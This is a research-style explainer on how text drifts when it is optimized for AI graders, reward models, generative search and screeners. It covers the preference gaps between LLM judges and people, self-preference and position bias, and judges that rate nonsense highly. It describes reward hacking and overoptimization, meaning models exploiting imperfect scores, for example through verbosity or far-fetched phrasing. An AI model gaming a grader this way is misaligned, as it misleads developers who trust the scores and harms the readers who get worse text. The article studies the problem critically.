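# How text changes when it is optimized for AI readers, and how to tell whether people lose by it

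## AI readers, human readers and what counts as drift

An AI reader is any AI system that scores, ranks, summarizes or learns from a text. Many writers now reach people through such systems. A recruiter may open only the applications that a program ranked near the top, and someone who types a question into a search engine may read a machine-written answer and never visit the pages behind it. Some writers have begun to adjust to AI readers, and so have the companies that build chatbots, whose models learn to write partly by producing text for other models to score. These adjustments may push text toward features that raise a machine's score but do nothing for people, or leave them worse off.

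How much machine reading goes on is hard to pin down. Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear, in *Content Independence Day, one year on*, a 2026 report for the network company Cloudflare, say that non-human traffic passed half of all internet traffic for the first time this year. Most of those bots are not AI readers, though. In Cloudflare's review of 2025, AI bots other than Google's made 4.2% of requests for web pages, and Google's own crawler, which collects pages both for ordinary search and for AI, made another 4.5%. The change in what crawlers are for is easier to see. Among those whose purpose Cloudflare can identify, AI training accounted for 52% of requests in June 2026, up from 22% in spring 2025. (Cloudflare sells tools for controlling crawlers, so it has an interest in the subject.)

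### Four kinds of AI reader

Most AI readers today run on a language model, a program trained on a very large body of text to predict the next word or piece of a word. It can write by adding one piece after another. With suitable instructions, it can also grade, sort or summarize what somebody else wrote.

An AI grader is a language model used to score a text or to choose the better of two. Researchers call it an LLM judge. Developers use graders to test finished models and to train new ones.

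In reinforcement learning, a system tries something, receives a numerical reward, and shifts toward whatever earned higher rewards. The reward is easy to define in a game, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out, because a win counts as positive and a loss as negative. No such rule exists for a good summary or a tactful reply, so developers show people two outputs for the same request and ask which is better. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict those choices. It usually gives each output a score, and the difference between two scores determines the predicted chance that a person will prefer one output to the other. Equal scores mean an even chance, while a one-point lead gives the higher-scoring output a chance of about 73%. Developers then train the language model to earn high scores from the reward model while staying close to the model it started from. This process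 is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

Human comparisons are expensive, so reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) gets its scores from an AI grader instead of people. A statistical survey, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), describes this as replacing the probability that a person prefers output 1 to output 2 with the probability that an AI model does. Some versions still train a reward model on the grader's choices. Others skip the reward model. For example, *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023) introduced a direct method that gets the reward from a ready-made language model during training.

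Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook with the same main title as the survey, calls AI feedback low in noise and high in bias. An AI grader gives much the same verdict each time, and its errors tend to go in the same direction. This matters for drift because a model in training can learn to exploit consistent errors far more easily than scattered ones. The graded texts themselves are usually not used again, but the change in the model affects everything it writes afterwards.

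**Search systems.** A generative search engine retrieves relevant pages and writes an answer from them, often with citations. Google, whose system finds the pages in its search index, calls this technique retrieval-augmented generation in its guide for website owners. The model may also run several related searches at once. For a question about a lawn full of weeds, it might search for the best herbicides and for ways to remove weeds without chemicals.

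Martinez (2026), in *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines*, breaks the process into stages. The engine decides whether to search, gathers candidate pages, ranks them, and passes the top few to a model that writes the answer and attaches citations. Only after that does a person read, click or ignore the result. Editing a page so that these engines use or cite it more is called generative engine optimization (GEO). Its usual measure is visibility, the share and position of a source's material in the answer.

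Advice on how to write for such systems conflicts. *Baby Shoggoth Is Listening*, a 2025 essay in The American Scholar about people who write for AI, reports that public relations advisers recommend a clear structure, stated intentions and as many headings as possible. It sums up their advice as "you must write more like ChatGPT". Google tells site owners that they don't need to write in a special way, because its systems understand synonyms and general meaning. Both have an interest in what they recommend, since the advisers sell a service and Google wants to protect its rankings from manipulation. Neither piece of advice comes with a test of what human visitors think of the resulting text.

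A **screener** scores or sorts documents before a person decides on them. Résumés are the obvious example, but companies also adapt the tone of their financial filings to the algorithms that download them, as Cao, Jiang and colleagues found in *How to Talk When a Machine is Listening?* (2023). *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) examines self-preference, an AI grader's tendency to favour text from its own model more than the text's quality explains. In hiring, this would give an advantage to applicants who happened to use the same model as the employer's screener. Screeners can also change what documents are judged on. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) found that when reviewers for ICLR, a machine-learning conference, had language models write their reviews, those reviews put significantly less weight on the clarity and significance of the research.

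**Models that learn from the text.** The last kind of reader is a model that trains on the text, and people see the effects later in what the model writes. In *writing online*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern argues that much of the value of writing now lies in getting it into language models, and says he would pay to make sure his website is in their training data. Scott Alexander's *Writing For The AIs* (Astral Codex Ten, 2025) distinguishes three aims people have in writing for models: passing on what they know, winning models over to their beliefs, and hoping that a future system will be able to simulate them. He is sceptical about persuasion, because one essay is a tiny fraction of the training text and companies' later training will outweigh it on sensitive subjects such as religion.

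Authors who write for a model in training get no score for their text, so they are mostly guessing. Developers exert stronger pressure because they choose what goes into the training data. If more and more of that data comes from other models, repeated training can lead to model collapse, a loss of rare forms and of quality.

### Style drift and its outcomes

Style drift is a systematic change in wording, length, structure or tone that results from optimizing for a reader's score. A thousand pages that all acquire the same headings after their owners start trying to get cited would count as drift, but one oddly formatted page would not. The term is neutral, because a change that raises an AI reader's score can help people, harm them or make no difference to them.

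Optimizing text for AI readers can improve it for people too. An AI grader may catch a missing fact or a muddled sentence, as a human editor would. Lee and colleagues trained models on AI feedback for summarization and for helpful and harmless dialogue, and got results comparable to training on human feedback.

Sometimes optimizing a text raises the machine's score without making the text better or worse for human readers. A few extra headings, for example, may neither help nor hinder them. Such changes can still hurt people who are competing for something. If two applicants are equally good but only one has learned which phrasing the screener scores highly, that applicant gets the interview, even though neither résumé has become worse to read.

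Harmful drift is the remaining case, in which the AI reader's score goes up while the text's value to people goes down. It can happen without anybody intending it. Suppose a grader's score equals a draft's value to people plus a bonus for certain features the grader rewards. Draft A is worth 7 to people and has none of those features. Draft B is worth 6, but its features add 2 points. The grader scores A at 7 and B at 8, so it picks B, which raises the score by 1 and lowers the value to people by 1.

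The grader in this example is not a bad one. It gives full credit for everything people value, and its only fault is the bonus. Now put two other drafts in B's place, one at a time:

| Draft | Value to people | Bonus for machine-pleasing features | Grader's score | Outcome compared with A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 0 | 7 | (starting point) |
| B | 6 | 2 | 8 | People lose |
| C | 8 | 0 | 8 | Both readers gain |
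| D | 7 | 1 | 8 | Only the machine's score rises |

All three replacements score 8, so nobody can tell from the score alone which outcome has occurred. A higher score from the same grader would not help, so people have to judge the outcome separately.

Draft B doesn't show that picking the highest-scoring draft harms people on average. The grader picks a worse draft only when the bonus outweighs the loss of value, and how often that happens depends on how value and bonus are related. Suppose that in a large pool of drafts, value and bonus vary independently and follow bell curves of the same width. Picking the draft with the highest score then still raises the value to people on average, by half as much as it raises the score. In a pool like this, selection does harm on average only if the features themselves make drafts worse for people, so that drafts with the most of them tend to be much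 worse. Padding could plausibly do this, since every needless sentence takes up a reader's time, but a neat list of headings is less likely to.

Strong optimization makes matters worse. Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes what usually happens when a model is trained against an imperfect score. Early on, high scores go along with real quality. With further training, the model starts to produce kinds of text that were rare in the evaluator's training data, and the evaluator's scores are least reliable on such text. When the score keeps rising while the real objective suffers, the survey calls this reward hacking, and it counts verbosity as one form.

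An earlier experiment, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this effect under controlled conditions. Because human judgements are expensive, the researchers used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judges. The gold model labelled the data used to train a second reward model, the proxy. The researchers then optimized against the proxy, either by reinforcement learning or by generating several outputs and keeping the one the proxy scored highest. Too much optimization by either method could lower the gold score, though the shape of the curve differed between the two. The experiment is good evidence about the mechanism but not about human readers, because none took part.

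The method of optimization affects how hard the damage is to undo. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, distinguishes training that changes a model's weights, selection among its finished outputs, and revision of the instructions in its prompt. All three can exploit a grader's mistakes. But selection doesn't change the model, so the drift stops when selection stops, whereas a model whose weights have changed keeps writing in the new way after the grader is removed.

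### What a full demonstration needs

To show that people lose when text is optimized for AI readers, a researcher has to establish three links:

1. AI readers and human readers prefer different versions of a text.
2. Optimization moves the text toward the version that AI readers prefer.
3. People judge the moved text worse than the text it replaced.

Testing the first link means measuring the preference gap, the difference between how often AI readers and human readers choose the same version of a text. (A machine's "preference" is only its tendency to score one version above another.) The gap can be large. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), each pair set a story by a leading model that reasons at length before answering against a story by a model that does not. An AI grader chose the reasoning model's story in 98.3% of pairs and people chose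 it in 55.2%, a gap of 43 percentage points. Nobody optimized the stories for the grader, so the result bears only on the first link.

Two readers can each choose the longer text 60% of the time and still disagree about many individual pairs, so a small gap between their rates doesn't show that they agree. Studies should therefore also report agreement pair by pair. Even agreement on ordinary text does not guarantee agreement on optimized text because, as the reward-hacking survey explains, optimization selects for cases where the score is wrong.

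Testing the second link requires comparing text before and after optimization, preferably alongside text that went through the same process without the AI reader's score. Without that comparison text, the effects of new training data or a change in fashion could be mistaken for drift.

Testing the third link requires people to compare the optimized text with the version it replaced. Comparing machine prose with human prose answers a different question. The result also depends heavily on which people are asked. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) compared trained writers with models imitating acclaimed authors. Lay readers preferred the AI versions. Expert readers strongly preferred the human versions when the models worked from a prompt with examples, but preferred the AI versions once the models had trained further on the authors' books. *The Reader is the Metric* (2025) collects earlier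 comparisons that conflict in a similar way. Average readers in one study rated AI text above that of top writers, while literary experts in two others preferred the professionals' work. A finding that people dislike optimized text is therefore hard to interpret without knowing who they were. Preference is also an incomplete measure of a text's value, since a reader may enjoy a confident answer that is false.

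Most studies test only one or two of these links. Martinez reviewed 45 studies of GEO and related questions and found that most optimize the stages between a page entering the model's context and being cited, while far fewer observe what users do. Such studies provide evidence for the second link but leave the third open. Lambert comes closer, describing gains on AI-graded leaderboards that human votes did not match. But the lack of a matching gain doesn't show that people lost anything, so the result fits draft D in the table as well as draft B.

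Evidence from other settings can't simply fill the gaps. A preference gap in fiction, a successful rewrite of a shopping page and a complaint about padded chatbot answers involve different graders, texts and people. For them to show together that people lose by optimization, the feature that the AI reader overrates must be the same one that optimization increases and that makes the text worse for the people who have to read it.

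## Comparing the preferences of AI and human readers

To find out whether AI readers and people prefer different versions of a text, a researcher doesn't need to train a model or wait for a website to change. It is enough to put the same choices in front of both and compare the answers:

1. Take one item, such as a product, and get two descriptions of it that contain the same facts, one from a person and one from a model.
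2. Ask the AI reader to choose between them, then ask again with the order swapped.
3. Give the same pairs and the same question to people who don't know where either text came from.
4. Let people answer that they have no preference, and count those answers separately.
5. Subtract the people's rate of choosing the model's text from the AI reader's rate to get the preference gap.

If a comparison skips a step, the preference it finds could have another explanation. If the model's version contains more facts, readers may choose it just for the information. And if people know that a machine wrote one of the texts, their answers partly reflect what they think of machines.

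### Products, papers and films

In *AI–AI bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) followed most of these steps with 109 products from a shopping site, 100 scientific papers and 250 films. Five language models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 3.1 70B, Mixtral 8x22B and Qwen2.5 72B) each described the items. Each model then chose between the human description and a model's, and did this for the descriptions from all five models. The prompts resembled questions someone might ask an assistant about which product to choose, which paper to include in a literature review or which film to buy. Both descriptions in a pair referred to the same item, so neither answer could get the customer a better product.

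The researchers controlled the content more tightly for some items than for others. For products, GPT-4 reduced the human listing to its features, without the promotional language, and the models wrote from those features and the product's title. For papers, the models read everything except the original abstract. The researchers also asked them to match the length of the human abstract, because their abstracts were otherwise two to three times as long. For films, the models got only the title and year and had to rely on what they had learned in training, so their summaries could differ from the human ones in facts as well as wording.

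People judged only the texts by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The table gives the share of choices that went to the model's text.

| Writer | Item | People | AI selectors | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Products | 36% | 89% | 53 |
| GPT-4 | Paper abstracts | 61% | 78% | 17 |
| GPT-4 | Films | 58% | 70% | 12 |
| GPT-3.5 | Products | 29% | 66% | 37 |
| GPT-3.5 | Paper abstracts | 49% | 60% | 11 |
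| GPT-3.5 | Films | 57% | 56% | −1 |

People usually preferred the human-written product descriptions, while the models usually preferred GPT-4's. Each of the five models chose GPT-4's product text between 77% and 95% of the time, according to a reanalysis by Żatuchin (2026), *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*. People also leaned towards GPT-4's abstracts and film summaries, but less strongly than the models did.

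The prompt for product descriptions asked for text that was attractive to buyers, but that instruction can't account for most of the effect. *AI AI Bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2024), the preprint of the same study, also tested a prompt that asked for a plain product listing. With that prompt, the rate of choosing GPT-4's descriptions changed by three points or less for seven of the preprint's eight selectors. For the eighth, Llama 3 70B, it dropped from 89% to 79%.

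To estimate how much of the AI preference is a mistake, Laurito and colleagues treat the human rate as a plausible upper limit on what real quality could explain. This is an assumption, because a model might notice something useful that people miss, and the preprint says that models could be "superhuman" shoppers. That seems unlikely for products, since a better description doesn't improve the product. But an abstract is a sample of the paper's own writing and may indicate something about the rest. The preprint accordingly called the product result a clear case of bias and the paper result inconclusive. The journal version, which added the films, describes the overall evidence as strong.

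### Thirteen human judges

The experiment's main weakness is its small number of human judges. Thirteen research assistants took part, six for each kind of item, and Laurito and colleagues call the results preliminary. With so few judges, details such as how ties are treated can affect the results.

For GPT-4's product descriptions, Laurito and colleagues reported the human counts in the preprint. People chose the model's text 59 times and the human's 138 times, and had no preference 17 times, which makes 214 judgements. There are three ordinary ways to turn these numbers into a share:

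- Keep the ties in the total without crediting them to either text: 59 / 214 = 28%.
- Leave the ties out: 59 / 197 = 30%.
- Give half of each tie to each text: 67.5 / 214 = 32%.

The preprint used the first of these three ways of handling ties. Leaving ties out makes the comparison fairer, because the models had to choose and the researchers discarded any answer in which a model didn't. None of the three gives the 36% in the journal version. Crediting every tie to the model does, but the same rule doesn't reproduce the journal's figure for GPT-3.5's descriptions, so the human data or how they were treated probably changed between the two versions.

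The choice of rule changes the product result by four points, which hardly matters compared with the 53-point gap. Sampling error matters more. For a share *p* based on *n* independent judgements, the usual 95% interval is *p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For 59 out of 197, the interval is roughly 24% to 36%.

But the judgements weren't independent, because each person made many of them and someone who dislikes one machine-written advertisement may well dislike the next. Suppose six people made about 33 judgements each, and the correlation between two judgements by the same person is just 0.05. The 197 judgements then carry only as much information as about 76 independent ones, and the interval widens to about 20% to 40%. Its upper end is still far below 77%, the lowest figure for any AI selector. The product gap is too big to be due to chance, though six research assistants don't represent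 shoppers well.

By the same calculation, the evidence for a gap is weaker for papers. People chose GPT-4's abstract 167 times and the human one 88 times, with 24 ties. That is 60% including ties in the total and 65% excluding them. Allowing for six judges in the same way gives an interval of about 55% to 76%. GPT-3.5 chose GPT-4's abstracts 69% of the time in the final data, well inside that range. The average for AI selectors was 78%, only just outside it. There may be a real gap between people and AI selectors on abstracts, but it could be small.

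### How position bias hides a preference

Language models often pick a text because of where it appears in the prompt. Laurito and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B chose the first of two products 73% of the time. Showing every pair in both orders keeps this bias from favouring either writer, but position still affects the model's individual choices.

In their example, a selector picks the first item in 80% of cases, and in the other 20% it picks the model's text nine times out of ten. The model's text comes first in half of all presentations, so position alone gives it 0.8 × 0.5 = 40% of the total. The other cases add 0.2 × 0.9 = 18%. The observed rate of 58% looks like a mild preference, although the selector chose the model's text 90% of the time when it responded to the content.

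Position bias pulls the measured rates of AI selectors towards 50%. If the true rate is above 50%, as it seems to be here, the measured preference is too small. To correct for this, researchers can record each answer and separately analyze the pairs where the selector chose the same text in both orders.

Żatuchin could do this for 27 of the runs, in which the first item was chosen between 11% and 92% of the time. In the median run, order decided the outcome for 40% of the items. Correcting for order can reverse a conclusion. In the raw figures, Llama chose its own product descriptions about 20 percentage points less often than the other models chose them, but 2 points more often after Żatuchin removed the items decided by order.

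Order probably affects a selector's choice most when the texts differ little. *Blind to the Human Touch* (2026), a study of AI graders comparing summaries, found more position bias when the machine's summary resembled the human one. If a grader picks each of two similar texts close to 50% of the time, it may therefore have barely compared them.

### A shared taste for machine prose

Models that prefer model-written text might each favour their own writing, or they might all favour the kind of prose that models produce. If each model favours its own writing, a developer can fix the problem by using an AI grader from another company. If the preference is shared, switching graders would not help, and a website owner who tunes a page for one AI search engine would largely have tuned it for the rest.

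Because the same five models wrote and selected, the results for each kind of item form a five-by-five grid. Żatuchin rebuilt all three grids from the public data and fitted this formula to each:

yᵢⱼ = μ + aᵢ + bⱼ + γ[i = j] + eᵢⱼ

Here yᵢⱼ is the share of trials in which selector j chose writer i's text over the human's, and μ is the overall average. The term aᵢ adjusts for how often selectors in general choose writer i's text, and bⱼ for how often selector j chooses model text in general. The own-model premium, γ, applies only when writer and selector are the same model, and eᵢⱼ is the residual. In a complete grid, γ equals the average of the five own-model cells minus the average of the other twenty. For products, that is 78.8% minus 77.5%, or 1.3 percentage points.

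To test whether chance could produce such a premium, Żatuchin relabelled which selector counted as each writer's "own" model in all 120 possible ways and recalculated γ each time. For products, 29 of the 120 labellings gave a premium at least as large as the real one. Pooled over products, papers and films, the premium was 1.9 points (95% interval −0.8 to 4.6, p = 0.14), which isn't statistically significant. Films came closest to significance, with a premium of 5.4 points (p = 0.07).

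The test had a 97% chance of detecting a pooled premium of 5 points, so its null result makes a large premium unlikely, but it could easily have missed a premium of 2 or 3 points. For comparison, the gap between people and the individual AI selectors on GPT-4's product text is 41 to 59 points.

Żatuchin runs Rankfor.AI, a company that sells measurements of how AI engines describe brands, and acknowledges that the question is relevant to its business. The risk of bias is limited because the underlying counts are public and the figures rebuilt from them match the published ones in all 75 cells. A bigger limitation is that all five models date from 2024 or earlier.

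Other work also points to a shared preference among models. The graders in *Blind to the Human Touch* preferred machine-written summaries to human ones even when a different and smaller model had written them. Żatuchin applied the same test to an older grid from a question-answering experiment and found a large own-model premium of 14.8 points. But each model in that experiment chose between a passage it had written and one retrieved from elsewhere, and its own passage repeated the answer it already held to be correct, so agreement with the content could explain the premium as well as style could.

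### Self-preference once quality is controlled

When a model picks its own answer, that answer may be the better one. To separate self-preference from quality, *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared each grader's verdicts with a "gold" judgement that combined the verdicts of three other strong models.

In one comparison, Qwen2.5-72B chose its own answers over those of Llama-3.1-70B 52.3% of the time, while the gold judgement favoured Qwen's answers 54.5% of the time. If anything, then, Qwen slightly underrated its own answers. Without the gold judgement, Qwen would have seemed to favour itself, because Llama chose Qwen's answers only 50.0% of the time.

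Small models did show self-preference after this correction. The smallest Qwen2.5 model exceeded the gold rate by 41.7 points, compared with 2.1 points for a version 28 times its size. Style explained much of the excess. When another model rewrote both sets of answers in the same style, the excess for Llama-3.1-8B fell from 18.7 points to 7.2.

This method can isolate self-preference, but it can't measure how models' preferences differ from people's, because the gold judges are language models too. If all models share a preference for machine prose, subtracting the gold judgement removes that preference along with the quality. Chen and colleagues checked the gold judgement against human annotators on 100 pairs of model-written answers. The gold judges and the annotators chose the larger model's answer at similar rates, 66% and 63%, but they agreed on only 74 of the 100 pairs.

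Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, controlled for quality by using only pairs of answers that two benchmark models had scored within a quarter of a point of each other on a ten-point scale. They showed each pair to a grader in both orders and counted how often it chose its own answer both times. From this they subtracted a baseline, which was how often the same grader chose a designated answer both times when neither answer was its own. They didn't use 50% as the baseline because graders contradict themselves when the order changes.

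Of 20 models, eight favoured their own answers, nine disfavoured them and three showed a bias near zero. LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer in 74.1% of pairs against a baseline of 43.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 19.3% against a baseline of 42.2%. Some of this may not be self-preference, because the baseline corrects for inconsistent grading but, unlike Żatuchin's formula, has no term for a writer whose answers appeal to every grader. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, a study of résumés, also reports a bias that differs from model to model, according to Żatuchin's survey of the field.

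### Labels can change the score

Graders sometimes know, or think they know, who wrote a text. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of this belief by having models judge sets of story ideas instead of prose. Ten recent models each picked sets of 20 ideas from a fixed list of 200, and all ten then scored the sets on a seven-point scale.

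Without labels, seven of the ten models gave their own sets higher average marks. But sets that earned high marks from their own model often earned them from the others too. The advantage shrank to 0.003 points when the researchers adjusted for the quality of the sets and the severity of the graders, and left out two graders that gave nearly everything the same marks. Labeling a set as the grader's own, rather than another language model's, raised its score by 0.43 points regardless of who had made it.

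Even a filename can change the score an AI gives a document. In *Same Text, Different Filename*, Popov (2026) had GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon score four of his own documents under names such as "Document_from_ChatGPT" and "Document_from_Sergey". On average, the AI names lowered GPT's and Gemini's scores and raised Claude's, by only 0.1 to 0.2 points out of ten. The effect on single documents was sometimes larger. Claude scored one document 0.75 points higher, and another 0.56 points lower, when the filename named Claude instead of a rival.

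Popov then repeated the test with 90 texts written by the three model families. When the filenames didn't identify the author, the GPT and Gemini graders scored their own family's texts 0.34 and 0.55 points higher than predicted from the general tendencies of writers and graders. Claude scored its own family's texts 0.28 points lower. So some current models show self-preference, and Żatuchin's null result shouldn't be generalized to them.

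All three graders also gave those 90 texts slightly lower marks under AI names than under human ones. The blind comparisons would lead one to expect the opposite, so a preference for AI prose and a reaction to an AI's name seem to be separate effects. A test that leaves authors' names in the files will mix the two.

### When people choose the machine's text too

People don't necessarily dislike machine prose, despite the result of the product experiment. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts*, Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025) showed 254 Czech speakers pairs of short passages, one the real continuation of a human text and the other GPT-4o's continuation of the same text. Asked which was easier to read, participants chose the human passage only about 30% of the time. They also tended to guess that the easier passage was the human one, so they often mistook GPT-4o's passage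 for human writing.

However, the two passages didn't contain the same facts, and the prompt had told the model that accuracy was unnecessary. Part of the advantage could come from simpler content.

A model usually changes the content less when it edits a human text than when it writes a new one. Miletić and Falk (2026), in *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?*, had GPT-3.5 polish passages from research papers on language technology and asked 20 experts in the field to rate both versions. Overall, the experts found the polished text clearer and more exciting, though they also expressed negative attitudes to language models. In *LLM or Human?* (2026), 45% of participants preferred an abstract that a model had edited, against 27% to 28% for one written entirely by a human or by a model. The preference came mainly from the "info" condition, where 55% chose the edited version, so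 what participants knew about the texts may have influenced their choices, as well as the wording. Still, an experiment that compares only human and fully generated texts leaves out the kind these participants chose most often.

*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) found a split between lay and expert readers of fiction, like the one in *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) found that a blind AI grader favoured AI stories in a way that human raters did not.

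The evidence that AI readers have a bias people don't share is strongest where people preferred the text the AI didn't, as they did with products, and weakest where both preferred the same text.

Reading effort can also be estimated without asking people which text they find easier. Cekini, Biondi and colleagues (2026), in *The Cognitive Cost of LLM Writing*, compared 496 articles with rewrites by a language model instructed to preserve the information. To estimate reading time, they trained a separate model on recordings of people's eye movements. The rewrites were shorter and had a slightly lower predicted reading time overall, but they used longer, rarer words and had a higher predicted time per word. A reader might therefore finish sooner while working harder on each sentence. However, the researchers didn't record anyone's eye movements on the 496 pairs, so these reading times are a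 model's estimates of how people would read them.

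## Testing AI graders on fiction

Fiction is hard for any grader to judge because a story has no correct answer to check it against. The only standard is readers' opinions, which differ.

*Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* reports a study in which seven students of English and psychology read the same 60 pairs of AI-written stories and chose the story they preferred in each pair. Any two readers chose the same story only 51.9% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The readers gave different weight to qualities such as engagement and authenticity. Carelessness doesn't explain the disagreement, since all seven agreed on some pairs and most were consistent in their own choices.

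*The Reader is the Metric* found a similar pattern among 101 readers of 1,471 stories. It modelled each reader's preferences using 17 features of the text, and the readers fell into two groups. One, mostly lay readers, gave more weight to readability and a rich vocabulary, while the other, mostly experts, cared more about how themes develop, how the rhetoric varies and how emotions change.

Disagreement among readers limits how often any grader can match their choices. If a share *s* of readers prefers one story of a pair, two randomly chosen readers agree with probability *s*² + (1 − *s*)². Agreement of 51.9% corresponds to an *s* of about 0.60. Even a grader that always picked the more popular story would then match an individual reader only about 60% of the time. To show that a grader is biased, a study therefore has to find errors that go in a consistent direction, not just frequent disagreement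 with readers.

### High marks for nonsense

Christoph Heilig of Ludwig Maximilian University in Munich found an error of this kind in OpenAI's GPT models, as The Star reported in *ChatGPT's taste for literary nonsense sparks alarm* (2026). He started with three plain sentences in which a man walks down a street in the rain and sees a surveillance camera. He then made the wording more and more far-fetched, using words from categories such as the body, film noir and technical jargon, and asked the models to rate the literary quality of each version out of 10.

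The most extreme versions were almost meaningless. One contained the phrase "eschaton pooling in existential void beneath fluorescent hum", and GPT rated it highly. Heilig repeated the tests many times on models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. The models consistently rated nonsense higher, even when they reasoned before answering. Nonsense in an argument also changed how they rated it, sometimes for the better and sometimes for the worse.

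Heilig says the AI graders that companies use in development could pass such a weakness from one model version to the next, and that his tests showed this happening. If AI graders had rewarded GPT-5 for such phrases in training, that would explain the ratings. But ratings by finished models can't show where the preference came from. The models could also have learned it from human writing that praises difficult poetry.

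After Heilig published a similar experiment in August 2025, he noticed GPT calling some of his phrases a "literary experiment". He suspects that someone at OpenAI had modified the model to recognize them. If so, later tests with the same phrases would make the weakness look smaller than it is.

Language models, at least small ones, can begin to favor nonsense before any training on preferences. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, studied OLMo-2 and Zephyr, two families of open models with 7 billion parameters whose developers released a copy after each stage of training. Each of the seven copies chose between short stories and the same words in random order. When asked which was better, every copy chose the real story at least 88% of the time. When asked which was more creative, the two base models still chose the real story 95% and 88% of the time, but all five later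 copies failed.

Zephyr did worst after the stage in which it learned by imitating example answers, when it called the scrambled words more creative 87% of the time. The next stage, training on ranked pairs of answers, reduced this to 60%. Nik Khah and Bahreini think the model took "creative" to mean "unusual". GPT may have interpreted Heilig's question about literary quality in the same way. Asking it simply which version is better would help to find out.

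Henry Shevlin, of the University of Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, agreed that nonsense can distort a model's judgement but doubted that people are very different. He said almost all forms of intelligence have blind spots and biases. The Star mentions no human ratings of Heilig's sentences, so his tests don't answer this objection, but having people rate the sentences would. Even if people were just as easy to impress, the weakness could do more damage in a grader, because a phrase that works once can work on every copy of the model. Shevlin also warned that processes with little human oversight are open to exploitation, and gave the example of journals that use language models to review submissions.

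### Eleven ratings for each story

*The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* had 115 people and one AI grader, Llama 3.3 70B, rate stories for creativity and ten related qualities on a five-point scale. People wrote 100 of the stories for WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where users write stories from short prompts, and five recent models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, wrote the other 100. The grader rated each quality in a separate request, so that its rating for fluency, say, couldn't influence its rating for originality.

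The table shows how far the AI stories' average mark was above the human stories' average for six of the eleven qualities.

| Quality | AI stories' lead, rated by people | AI stories' lead, rated by the AI grader |
|---|---|---|
| Creativity overall | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| Novelty | 0.15 | 0.70 |
| Fluency | 0.19 | 0.57 |
| Authenticity | 0.23 | 0.55 |
| Elaboration | 0.37 | 0.14 |
| Surprise | −0.13 | 0.13 |

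Averaged over eleven qualities, people rated the AI stories 0.14 points higher and the grader rated them 0.40 points higher. The difference in people's ratings was statistically significant only for authenticity and elaboration, while the grader's was significant for all eleven qualities.

For overall creativity, though, the two leads are almost the same size. The grader's lead is statistically significant because its marks hardly vary, and it gave every AI story 5 out of 5. Nobody can use those marks to choose between two AI stories, whether or not the grader is biased.

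The grader also seems to have scored creativity by different criteria than the people did. Its marks for creativity correlated most strongly with its marks for elaboration and not at all with its marks for surprise. The people's marks for creativity correlated with novelty, originality and surprise, among other qualities. On the human-written stories, the rank correlation between the grader's marks and the people's was 0.31 for elaboration, 0.23 for creativity and 0.01 for surprise, where 1 means both ranked the stories in the same order.

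Some of that mismatch comes from the human side of the comparison. Each story had only about two human ratings, so the averages are noisy. The human and AI stories also came from different prompts. Of the 115 raters, 105 were native Italian speakers, who could read the stories in either Italian or English. Gemini 3 Pro had translated the human stories, so some raters may have judged a machine's wording of them.

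### GPT-5's stories against GPT-4o's

The gap between people and the AI grader looks much wider in *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?*. GPT-5's stories got 60.0% of readers' votes against GPT-4o's, or 62.9% when GPT-5 reasoned for longer. The AI grader chose GPT-5's story in all 40 pairs. The grader combined five configurations of Llama and Qwen models, one for each of five qualities such as empathy and engagement. In one example pair from the study, readers' preferences varied across those qualities, while all five configurations favoured GPT-5's story.

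But 60% and 100% don't necessarily conflict. If 60% of readers preferred GPT-5's story in every pair, a grader that always followed the majority would pick GPT-5's story every time. Part of the 43-point gap in this study could therefore come from comparing pooled votes, which reflect how divided readers are, with a single verdict for each pair.

The pairs from the Chinese company DeepSeek give better evidence of bias. Its reasoning model, R1, got only 42.9% of readers' votes against V3, which doesn't have the same training in reasoning, yet the grader chose R1 in 19 of 20 pairs. If the grader had agreed with the majority of the seven readers in every pair, R1 would have won at least four of the seven votes in 19 pairs, or at least 54% of the total. With so few readers and pairs, the readers' slight preference for V3 could be due to chance, but that wouldn't explain why the grader chose R1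 almost every time.

This grader had looked reliable in an earlier test. The researchers had picked its configurations by trying them on older stories with human ratings, where its scores had a correlation of 0.64 with people's. Good and bad stories were easier to tell apart in that test because the older stories varied far more in quality than the new ones, which all came from leading models.

Sentence length may explain part of the grader's scores. The grader gave higher marks to stories with shorter sentences, and GPT-5's sentences were on average 6.5 words shorter than GPT-4o's. But readers also tended to prefer shorter sentences. R1's and V3's sentences are nearly the same length, so something else must explain the DeepSeek result.

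### Where the right answers come from

Benchmarks for fiction graders measure how often a grader picks the story that people preferred. The results depend heavily on how the researchers determined which story people preferred.

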